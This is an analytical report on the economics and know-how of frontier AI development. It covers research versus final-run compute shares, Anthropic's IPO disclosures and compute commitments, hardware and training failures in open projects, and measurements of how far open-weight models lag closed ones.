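The last column multiplies the two before it. A company pays for research some months before it releases the resulting model, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period to models released one quarter later. They converted each model's estimated FLOP into dollars by assuming a utilisation and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and repeated the calculation 50,000 times, varying the uncertain inputs.

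Utilisation may be the weakest of those inputs. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining, but for reinforcement learning they give 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Halving the utilisation doubles the estimated cost, so the choice of range matters for any model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Denain and Wu estimate that the final run of one of them, Hailuo 02, cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4–23.5%. That figure is somewhat too low because the research total still includes the video work. Z.ai's disclosed total covers only computing services from outside firms, so any research on its own machines would make its true share of final runs smaller than 12.3%.

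Even at the top of these ranges, final runs account for a minority of the spending. Their share of the FLOP would be larger, since experiments leave chips idle more often and so do less computation per dollar.

Under Cottier and colleagues' factor of 1.2 to 4, the final run would account for 25–83% of development compute. The companies' shares are lower. OpenAI's implies a factor of about 10, and even MiniMax's implies 4.4. Part of the gap arises because Cottier and colleagues set out to count the experiments behind a single model, while a company's research budget also covers models it abandons and ideas it may use years later. Part of it may be a real fall in the final run's share, since their evidence came from GPT-3 and other models of the early 2020s.

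If V3's final run took the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as final runs did at Z.ai or MiniMax, that research compute would have cost $25–45 million. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the actual share, so this is only an illustration of how much the famous figure may omit.

### Why experiments cost more than the run they prepare

A single experiment is far cheaper than a final run, but a developer needs many experiments. Suppose the final run costs 100 units. The team tests 200 ideas at 1 unit each, retests the best 20 at 5 units each, and rehearses the combined recipe three times at 20 units each. It also spends 100 units on a full-size model that turns out badly and is never released. Preparation costs 460 units in total, so the final run accounts for only 18% of the overall spending.

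Those numbers are invented, but Olmo 3's records show the same effect on a small scale. The team's 80 midtraining trials of mathematics data took about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP in total, if they all used the 7-billion-parameter model. The two midtraining runs of the finished 32B model took about 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Choosing the data for one subject therefore took nearly as much compute as midtraining the finished model.

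A developer has to pay for larger and larger trials of promising ideas, because some changes help a small model but not a large one, and others help only in large runs. A mistake in the final run wastes chip-hours and can also delay a product by months while competitors move ahead.

Denain and Wu list other uses of research compute, such as generating synthetic data and training models that the company never releases. These uses have probably grown with reinforcement learning, which depends on generated text.

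A company that knows which ideas worked for the leader can skip many of the failures, as Denain and Wu point out, so it may not need to spend as much on research. MiniMax's higher share would fit that explanation, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to tell.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus, the S-1 filing that American regulators require before a share sale, gives the most detailed view so far of a frontier developer. The company published it on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. The original prospectus does not list training runs as a separate cost. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* combines figures from the prospectus with the site's own estimates, which the table marks.

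| First half of 2026 | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | Anthropic |
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | Anthropic |
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | Anthropic, as "cost of revenue" |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion | Journalist's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | Journalist's estimate |

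The last figure is the compute bill minus the two figures above it. It comes to 66% of all compute and combines final runs, experiments and Anthropic staff's use of Claude. If Anthropic devoted the same share to final runs as the three companies in Denain and Wu's comparison, its final runs would have cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in six months, spread over several models. That range is consistent with the forecast of billion-dollar runs but does not confirm it.

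Comparing earlier press-based estimates with Anthropic's prospectus gives some idea of how far to trust such splits. Epoch AI used reporting by The Information to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, or $6.8 billion in all. The prospectus gives $7.33 billion for compute that year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, so the reports were fairly close. They were further off on total expenses, giving $9.7 billion when the prospectus gives $12.65 billion, perhaps because the leaked projections left out shares given to staff.

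Compute accounted for 58% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that compute made up $18.8 billion of the company's $34.5 billion in operating expenses, or 55%, in the first nine months of 2026. The rest covers staff, marketing, fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, and non-cash charges, including $2 billion in the third quarter for matching employees' donations to charity.

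The published figures do not list researchers' pay separately, but staff almost certainly cost much less relative to compute than they did for the four models Cottier and colleagues studied. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, according to Mowshowitz's commentary on the prospectus. At an assumed $1 million each, three times the typical pay in the 2024 estimate, they would cost $5.3 billion a year. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts compute spending in the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion.

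According to You, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, when it was already training models and selling access to them. Its compute spending has since grown fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. A newcomer with $433 million could have matched Anthropic's compute spending for all of 2023, but would now match only about four days of it.

Customers pay for much of this. Serving them cost Anthropic 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 88 cents a year earlier. Tom's Hardware calculates that partner fees and marketing leave the company with 66 cents of each dollar, which comes to nearly $11 billion for the half-year. That is more than enough to pay for the compute in the last row of the table, though staff and other costs still produced an operating loss of $693 million. A newcomer has no such revenue and would have to raise the money for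 research from investors. (Anthropic's serving costs may be lower than they would be with ample supply, since the company reports that demand has consistently exceeded its compute.)

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

A company cannot simply buy this much compute when it needs it. Anthropic contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and rents more at short notice when demand exceeds the plan. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company blamed its return to an operating loss mainly on this short-term compute, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill. It does not disclose the price difference, but a new company without long contracts would presumably pay the higher rate for all its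 compute.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. According to CNN Chile, about $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. The $69.8 billion is about equal to a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

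Earlier published totals were lower. In September, Reuters put the commitments at $518 billion or more, based on a confidential draft, and Tom's Hardware added up the deals in the October version to reach $782–807 billion. Journalists had to combine guaranteed minimums, upper limits and estimates, and Anthropic later signed more contracts. The company's own total is not a fixed amount either, as its largest contracts show.

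| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Whether Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google's TPUs, on lease | About $161.2 billion | Only on default |
| Google | TPUs | About $121.3 billion | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Amazon's Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
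| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | Mostly only if Microsoft breaches the contract |

The amounts come from Tom's Hardware, except for Google's, which Rijo took from the amended prospectus.

These contracts make a wrong forecast dangerous. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* cites Amodei's warning that a company that misjudges its growth by one year could go bankrupt. Anthropic can take the risk partly because it holds about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and partly because others borrow on its behalf. In one arrangement, a company set up for the purpose raised $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, with the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteeing most of the debt. Lenders would be unlikely to finance such a deal for a company that had never sold a model.

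### Chips, power and export rules

Two of Anthropic's largest suppliers, Google and SpaceXAI, train competing frontier models. Google and Amazon have invested about $23 billion and $18 billion in Anthropic, respectively, and both sell Claude through their clouds. Anthropic warns investors that these overlapping roles could create conflicts of interest. For example, a cloud company could raise its prices or favour its own models. Some critics call the arrangements circular, because the same companies put money into Anthropic and get it back when Anthropic rents their computing capacity.

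The frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI chips, so it is hard to argue that they have simply bought up the supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, out of a total equal to around 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's separate chip estimates put the combined fleets of the five American developers at the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, or roughly 30% of the total. The remaining chips are also in use, so a new buyer would have to outbid someone or wait for new capacity.

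Not all of this hardware suits frontier training either. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's cluster of more than 220,000 GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explains that the cluster was a poor fit for training Grok because it mixes different types of GPU, so Anthropic would use it mainly to serve customers. SpaceXAI kept a more uniform cluster for training. A chip count can therefore overstate how much training a company could do.

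Electricity also limits buyers who have money. Colossus 1 draws 300 megawatts, and a new data centre of that size needs a grid connection, transformers and cooling equipment, all of which can take years to arrange. Anthropic's prospectus lists delayed power connections, legal challenges and shortages of chips and equipment among its risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that in June 2026 the American energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. Anthropic has offered to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades its data centres need, which may remove one objection to a project but does not speed up the delivery of transformers.

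Anthropic told investors that demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to a draft that Reuters saw and KSL reported in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The company was justifying an enormous purchase, so this statement is weak evidence on its own. The higher price it pays for short-term capacity is better evidence, because a company with $132 billion in hand would not pay more than it had to.

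For Chinese developers, the obstacle is partly legal. The United States began restricting exports of the most capable AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for Chinese buyers, but the United States restricted that too a year later. The H800 matches the H100's peak speed, but Denain and Wu assumed lower utilisation for it because it moves data more slowly to and from memory and between chips. At 25% utilisation, for instance, a run needs about 1.6 times as many chip-hours as at the 41% that Olmo 3's team achieved. Export rules can therefore raise the cost of a run even for a company that obtains enough chips.

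### One run or a continuing programme

A large company or a rich government could probably find the billion dollars or so for one frontier-sized run. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent about that much every month on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A new developer that paid for a single run would also have to pay for experiments to work out what to train, and soon afterwards for another run, because the leading developers would have moved ahead. The barrier at the frontier therefore seems to be much more the cost of a continuing research programme than the price of one run, and the programme has to be large enough to persuade chip suppliers and lenders to commit years in advance.

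This supports a different form of Touvron and colleagues' claim about compute. They wrote about the compute required to train a model, and a few million dollars would now pay for Llama 2's.

The accounts cannot prove that the need for compute is why there are few frontier developers. A company may spend over half its budget on chips and still owe its position to a few hundred people whose pay is a very small share of that budget. A newcomer also might not need a research programme as large as Anthropic's, since it could copy some of the results.

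Developers could settle much of this by publishing a few more figures. The most useful would be the chip-hours of each final run alongside all research compute for the same period. If final runs took half of the total, the price of a run would matter far more than Denain and Wu's estimates suggest. A breakdown of the rest would separate the costs of discovery (experiments and failed runs), which a follower might avoid, from the cost of generating training data, which it would have to pay again for its own model. Separate figures for researchers' pay, in cash and in shares, would show whether staff costs have really fallen as far behind compute as the headcount suggests. Prices per chip-hour under short and long contracts would show how much more a newcomer pays for the same training. OpenAI has postponed its own share sale to 2027, and its prospectus may be the next chance to see some of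 these figures.

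## How much of the recipe is unwritten

Papers about language models usually describe the recipe that worked and leave out the failures. Tay's account of training at Reka was unusual in 2024 for including them, but a few open developers have since published their failures in detail. Their logs show what a developer has to add to the published recipe, and how much of that a team with enough chips could work out for itself.

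### Machines that break

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining Meta's largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. The chips work in sync, so a single failure can stop the whole job, which then restarts from the last checkpoint. Even so, the cluster spent over 90% of its time on useful training, and Meta's software handled all but three of the interruptions without much manual work.

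Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates that one H100 fails about every 50,000 hours, and the time between failures in a cluster shrinks in proportion to the number of chips. At that rate, a cluster of 480 has a failure roughly every four days, and a cluster of a million has one every three minutes. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes an open model with 65 billion parameters, reports hardware trouble almost every week on 480 GPUs. The team kept four spare servers beside the 60 in use and swapped them in as needed. A small team can handle failures this way, but a frontier developer has to automate the diagnosis and the restart.

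Some faults, known as silent data corruption, are harder to find because the chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites an estimate by Google that this happened every week or two while Gemini was in training. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs in which numerical faults caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. They then wrote a test that repeats the same training steps on one server and checks whether the results differ, which would indicate a fault. The job still achieved 95–97% effective training time. At this scale, good engineering seems to limit the training time lost to hardware failures to a few per cent, though a new team would have to build or obtain the tools first.

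### Training that goes wrong on working machines

Mistakes in software and design can waste far more. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how an experienced team trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens. Marin, an open project at Stanford, published a similar account of its 32-billion-parameter model.

| Symptom | Cause | How the team found it |
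|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3's training slowed sharply within hours | The storage system had moved some of the data to slower storage | The drops coincided with slow disk reads |
| Sudden slowdowns continued | The program that loads the data built an index that grew with the number of training steps | The drops appeared on any single server and shrank when the team set a shorter run |
| The loss became noisy | A replacement loader filled batches with consecutive pieces of one document | The team remembered a similar bug from years earlier |
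| After 1 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 scored below its smaller predecessor | Both halves of the split model started from the same random numbers | The team trained a small model with and without the split |
| Marin's loss kept jumping upwards | The attention layers were unstable | Several other remedies failed |
| Marin scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on a maths test | Test questions had leaked into the training data in a different format | The score changed greatly with the format of the prompt |

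The usual measurements can miss a fault, as they did with the random numbers in SmolLM3. The model was too large for one GPU, so the program divided its matrices between two. Each half should have started from different random values, but a bug gave both the same ones. The model still learned, and its loss curve looked normal, but it learned less than it should have. The team noticed only because it had saved checkpoints of the previous model and could compare the two at the same point in training. It found the bug within a day and started again. The restart and debugging took 46,080 GPU-hours, about $92,000 at $2 an hour. A team without an earlier model to compare might have finished training without noticing the problem.

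Marin's loss spikes took longer to fix. Large gradients usually preceded the spikes, so the team cut the maximum gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2. It then limited the size of each parameter update and skipped updates that were unusually large. By step 80,000, these limits no longer prevented the spikes. Rebuilding the optimizer's records of past updates and switching to another optimizer each helped for a few thousand steps before the spikes came back.

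The team finally added QK-Norm, which rescales the queries and keys before the attention layer multiplies them, so their products can't become extremely large. It kept the parameters from step 80,000 and let the altered layers relearn. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared. Keeping the parameters saved 2.7 trillion tokens of training, about two-fifths of the eventual total.

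Other developers had already reported that QK-Norm prevents spikes in large models, and Marin's team had considered it at the start. But the team's 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had been stable without it, and Meta seemed to have trained even larger models that way. The published evidence was mixed, so the team had to guess whether its own run needed QK-Norm.

### From small trials to the real run

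Both projects had tested their plans on smaller runs. Most of Marin's settings carried over from 8 to 32 billion parameters, but training became unstable. SmolLM3's trials used the full 3 billion parameters but only 100 billion tokens, too few for the loading fault to matter.

The loss itself seems to be more predictable. The Marin team publicly predicted a loss of 2.252 before it started training a larger mixture-of-experts model, and the final loss was slightly lower (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). This is stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, though the run used only about a tenth of the compute of Olmo 3 32B's pretraining.

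Choosing data from small trials is also difficult because the trials often can't show which data is better. Ettinger and colleagues explain that Olmo 3's small test models often did no better than chance on a benchmark, and that the differences between them could be smaller than the noise. On a test of 200 questions with four options each, a model that guesses will score 25% on average, with a standard error of about 3 points, so a 2-point gain is weak evidence that new data helped. The team pooled related tests, expanded or dropped the noisy ones, and developed substitute measures that detect progress before a small model can answer correctly.

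Hugging Face considers data curation by far the most influential part of training, and its team found that common sense and published advice could both mislead. Scientific papers from arXiv, an intuitive choice, can make small models worse because the papers' academic style is narrow. An earlier study recommended 25% code, but in trials for SmolLM3 that share clearly lowered scores on English tests, so the team used 10%. A newcomer can download good datasets and the Allen Institute for AI's tools for removing duplicates and mixing sources, but it still has to test whether a mixture suits its own model.

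Even a well-chosen data mixture can work poorly in training. After finding the leaked test questions, Marin's team also discovered that its shuffling method put related documents close together. The team discarded the last 1.07 trillion tokens of training and repeated that stage with better shuffling and different maths data. The score on the affected maths test, GSM8K, rose from 54.7 to 69.1.

### Tasks for reinforcement learning

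Reinforcement learning environments are probably the least documented part of the recipe. DeepSeek's engineers credited nearly all of their recent post-training gains to them. Closed frontier developers publish little about how many environments they build or what these cost.

In an invented example, if an engineer paid $100 an hour needs five hours to build and test one task, 20,000 tasks would cost $10 million. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but it is more than three times the cost of Olmo 3 32B. Models can now write many of the tasks, which replaces some of the wages with spending on compute.

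The algorithms are public, but Hugging Face warns that PPO and GRPO are notoriously tricky to implement, and that a tiny mistake in the KL penalty can waste days of compute. It recommends using existing software instead of writing new code. The Allen Institute for AI has also published the data for its reinforcement learning, and newcomers can start from that. It is unknown how far the public tasks fall short of the ones frontier developers use.

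### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure the value of know-how statistically. They collected the training compute and benchmark scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted one equation to all of them:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

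Here s is the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, corrected for guessing, and C is the training compute. Ten times the compute would raise a score of 30% to about 49%. The period term captures progress shared by all developers. The developer term captures how much better a company's models score than expected from their compute and date, and the remainder is specific to the individual model.

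Compute efficiency differs widely between companies. Microsoft's models did as well as small developers' models trained with about 60 times as much compute, while DeepSeek's did as well as those trained with only 2.3 times as much. Efficiency also varied greatly among models from the same company. Even after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

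At the frontier, compute mattered much more. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of their first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The left-hand side of the equation rose by 2.5. Greater compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's advantage 0.3, while the remainder subtracted 1.3. They conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

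This is the best direct evidence against know-how as the main barrier, but it has weaknesses. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, and the estimate in the data, 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is eight times the largest run on Epoch AI's list. If GPT-4.5 used no more than that largest run, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to about 2.2, which is still most of the improvement. The general pattern also held when the researchers removed the models whose compute estimates came from the same source as GPT-4.5's. The margins of error for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) are too wide to show whether these companies have any special advantage.

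The sample also leaves out reasoning models, and therefore most of the work on reinforcement learning environments. It includes only released models. A team that bought the chips, failed and published nothing would be strong evidence that know-how matters, but it would not appear in the data.

### Chips without results, and results without many chips

Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, is the usual example of a disappointing model from a company with plenty of compute. Meta also had experience, having already trained three generations of Llama. Epoch AI notes reports that Meta discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest version, in favour of a closed model. Meta then hired heavily for a new laboratory, and by October 2026 it was again among the frontier developers with Muse Wonder.

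That sequence suggests that Meta lacked the right people, and Meta evidently thought so too. But its supply of chips also grew over the same period, and its managers changed the laboratory's organisation as well as its staff. A company's total compute is also a poor guide to the compute behind any one model. Meta's model card for Maverick, the larger of the two versions it released, lists 17 billion active parameters and about 22 trillion training tokens, which implies roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4. Llama 4 may therefore have been weak partly because Meta never released the version with the most compute.

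The evidence that Grok used its compute inefficiently is weaker. Epoch AI suspects this of Grok 3 and Grok 4, but presents it as a guess. A separate estimate for larger models, by Mertens and colleagues, found that xAI got the most from its compute and Meta the least among the nine companies with a figure. That estimate is also inconclusive, because it is based on 61 models, relies partly on guesses about compute, and uses data that ends before Grok 4.

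Teams with little compute provide clearer evidence. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the people who ran Marin's model were mostly working on other projects at the time. Their base model averaged 65.2 on 19 tests, against 65.1 for Google's Gemma 3 27B and 68.1 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B. A small team using public methods thus matched a large company's open model of similar size. Hugging Face thinks two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3.

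Two models from the Allen Institute for AI show how much a better recipe can improve a model. Both have 32 billion parameters, but on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the OLMo 2 instruction model scored 0.9 and the newer Olmo 3.1 reasoning model scored 78.1. Most of that gain must come from post-training, because the models are the same size. But the institute also spent more compute on post-training and used text from stronger models.

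### Researchers' pay and what companies publish

If important knowledge exists mainly in people's heads, companies should pay well for it. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for living costs, the American companies pay about twice as much. Researchers move both out of the richest companies, for example from OpenAI to France's Mistral AI, and into them, for example from universities. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

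Rich companies can pay more for everything, so high pay for researchers doesn't prove that their knowledge is scarce. Anthropic's accounts also suggest that pay costs much less than chips, so a company that can afford frontier compute can also afford good researchers, if they are willing to join.

Hiring becomes more important as companies publish less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. Several indicators were made stricter in 2025, so the fall exaggerates the change. The average was also still four points higher than in 2023. Many indicators cover how models are used rather than how they are trained. DeepSeek scored only 32, although its technical reports are among the most useful for building a model.

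Google, OpenAI and xAI earned no points in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture. OpenAI had published the size and training compute of InstructGPT in 2022. The index lists training data and training compute among the subjects on which companies disclose least. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments. Frontier companies now disclose less about training, while open developers such as Marin disclose more than almost anyone did in 2023. The public recipe keeps improving, but it comes mostly from smaller models.

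### Know-how as the product of compute

Those who stress compute can reasonably reply that developers learn what works by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Epoch AI points out that transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, two companies with a great deal of compute. Mertens and colleagues may understate this effect because they measure only the compute used to train the released model. Anything a company learned from earlier experiments therefore counts as its special advantage.

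But the training logs show that compute is not enough. Almost any team could have paid for the two short runs on a small model that exposed SmolLM3's faulty random numbers. The team also needed an older model for comparison and had to recognize that SmolLM3's scores were too low. The fix for Marin's problem had already been published. Experience of this kind also takes time, because some problems appear only after tens of thousands of steps. A rich newcomer can run many small experiments at once, but a week of them won't teach it about problems that arise in the second month of a run.

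Many teams can also use the same know-how at once, whereas a chip can do only one job at a time. Once Marin had published its account of QK-Norm, every other team could apply the lesson. A gap in knowledge therefore tends to shrink after each discovery, while a developer has to pay for compute again with every new model. At the frontier, the newest problems appear first in runs that only a few companies can afford, so the argument that compute is the main barrier is largely right there. It is least convincing for a government or company that has just bought a large cluster but has no experienced team. Such a buyer could hire people and use the published logs, but it should expect to waste some early runs.

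## How closely developers with less compute can follow

If the shortage of frontier developers is temporary, companies with less compute should be catching up with the leaders. Researchers usually test this by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, since most makers of open-weight models have far smaller budgets. In 2026 the best open-weight models were three to eight months behind closed ones, depending on the test, and the evidence that this gap is shrinking is weak.

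### Measuring the lag

Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best models in the world by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Its researchers compared models on the company's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. For each day in that period, they found the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To allow for noise, they resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. The lag grew to six months when they replaced this lenient test with a requirement for a strictly higher score.

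Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025 (150.0), but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025 (153.5), so on scores alone it was at least five months behind. The lag could be shorter under the lenient test, because the margins of error are wider than the 1.9-point gap between Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

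The average gap in score was 8 points, which the researchers compare to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, so a four-month lag looks short for a gap of that size, probably partly because of the lenient test. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

Other measurements use narrower or tougher tests. In April 2026, CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on five subjects, from mathematics to cybersecurity, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models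 are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results on cybersecurity and on reasoning about furniture assembly.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model came out. Measuring the lag on release days therefore makes followers look closer than they usually are.

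| Measurement | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, broad index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the strict test |
| CAISI, five subjects, some tests unpublished | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | Models of April and June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | Data to 1 September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
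| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, broad index | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

Whether the lag appears to be shrinking depends on the benchmark. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated the shrinking lag on one popular index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date, though with a different index. Dborin had not trusted the extrapolation himself. When he repeated the exercise with 18 benchmarks, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months.

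In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the analyst firm SemiAnalysis make a more careful case that followers are getting faster. They divide the history of LLMs into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. In the first, Llama 2's largest model had a combined score of 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models did not close that gap until July 2024. They needed 8.5 months to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which the analysts treat as the start of the era of agents. The catch-up time roughly halved from each era to the next.

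Three eras are very few data points, and the measured lag depends on which frontier model is chosen as the starting point. Followers needed six months to match GPT-5.2, which came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and did better on the analysts' own tests. In the analysts' account, the gap also reopens whenever a leading company finds a new way to improve models, so even a faster catch-up would not end the shortage of frontier developers.

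### Why broad benchmarks may understate the lag

Developers can tune a model for public tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched American models about two months old in the results DeepSeek chose to report, but in CAISI's tests it matched GPT-5, which was then eight months old. V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 92% for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

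CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it did not pick them for their results. But tuning may not be the whole explanation, because the unpublished tests also involve different kinds of work. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed fairly steady on an independent index.

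*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. The private results could overstate the lag, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and those companies may serve a degraded version of the model.

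Closed developers also have unreleased models that nobody outside can test. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Followers also take time to release their models, so only the difference between the two delays should count toward the gap between them and closed developers, but nobody publishes the dates needed to calculate that difference.

A published model can also be too large for most people to run. Kimi K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup in Mozilla's report needs at least 64 AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it. The lag for someone with one server is therefore longer than the headline figure.

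### The same result with less compute

Developers with less compute can stay within months of the leaders because the compute needed for any given result keeps falling. If it falls fourfold in a year, a score that took 10^25 FLOP last year takes 2.5 × 10^24 this year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that the name may be misleading, since better training data could account for most of the saving.

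GPT-4 is a convenient example, because several later models reached a similar score on the Capabilities Index.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March version | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 126.0 |
| GPT-4, June version | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 121.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 121.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (base) | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 133.1 |

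Estimates of how quickly the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell differ considerably. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI, came very close to the June version of GPT-4 with about a ninth of the compute. At Olmo 3's cost per FLOP, GPT-4's training run would cost $39 million and Mixtral's about $4 million. Mixtral came out 13 months after GPT-4's first release, which suggests that the compute needed fell by a factor of nearly eight per year. But Epoch AI marks Mixtral's compute as speculative, and the March version of GPT-4 scored over 4 points higher. DeepSeek-V3 beat both versions 21 months after the first release with about a sixth of GPT-4's compute, which implies a fall by a factor of at least 2.8 per year.

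The price of using a model has also fallen. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's estimate that the price of GPT-4-level output dropped from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. AISI compared Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, on cyber tasks that both models always solved, and calculated costs of $12.50 and $0.28 per task, respectively. Those figures are based on advertised prices, so they reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins as well as better methods.

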